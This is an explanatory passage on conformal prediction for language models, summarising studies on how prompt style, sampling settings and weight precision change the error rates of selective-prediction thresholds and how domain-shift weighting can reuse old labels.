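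Smaller changes can matter too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studied a related method that decides which questions a model should answer, with a permitted error rate of 10%. A threshold set with ordinary prompts gave an error rate of 7.8% when the prompts used formal language, but 20.3% when they asked the model to reason step by step. Resetting the threshold with reasoning prompts lowered the second rate to 6.7%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights made a conformal method much less reliable than its original evaluation suggested, even when the questions stayed the same.

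A developer who changes the model, its settings or the prompt therefore needs new labelled answers. If only the questions change, the developer may be able to reuse the old labels. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new questions. This method requires a sample of the new questions but not their correct answers, and it works only as well as it estimates which old examples are similar.
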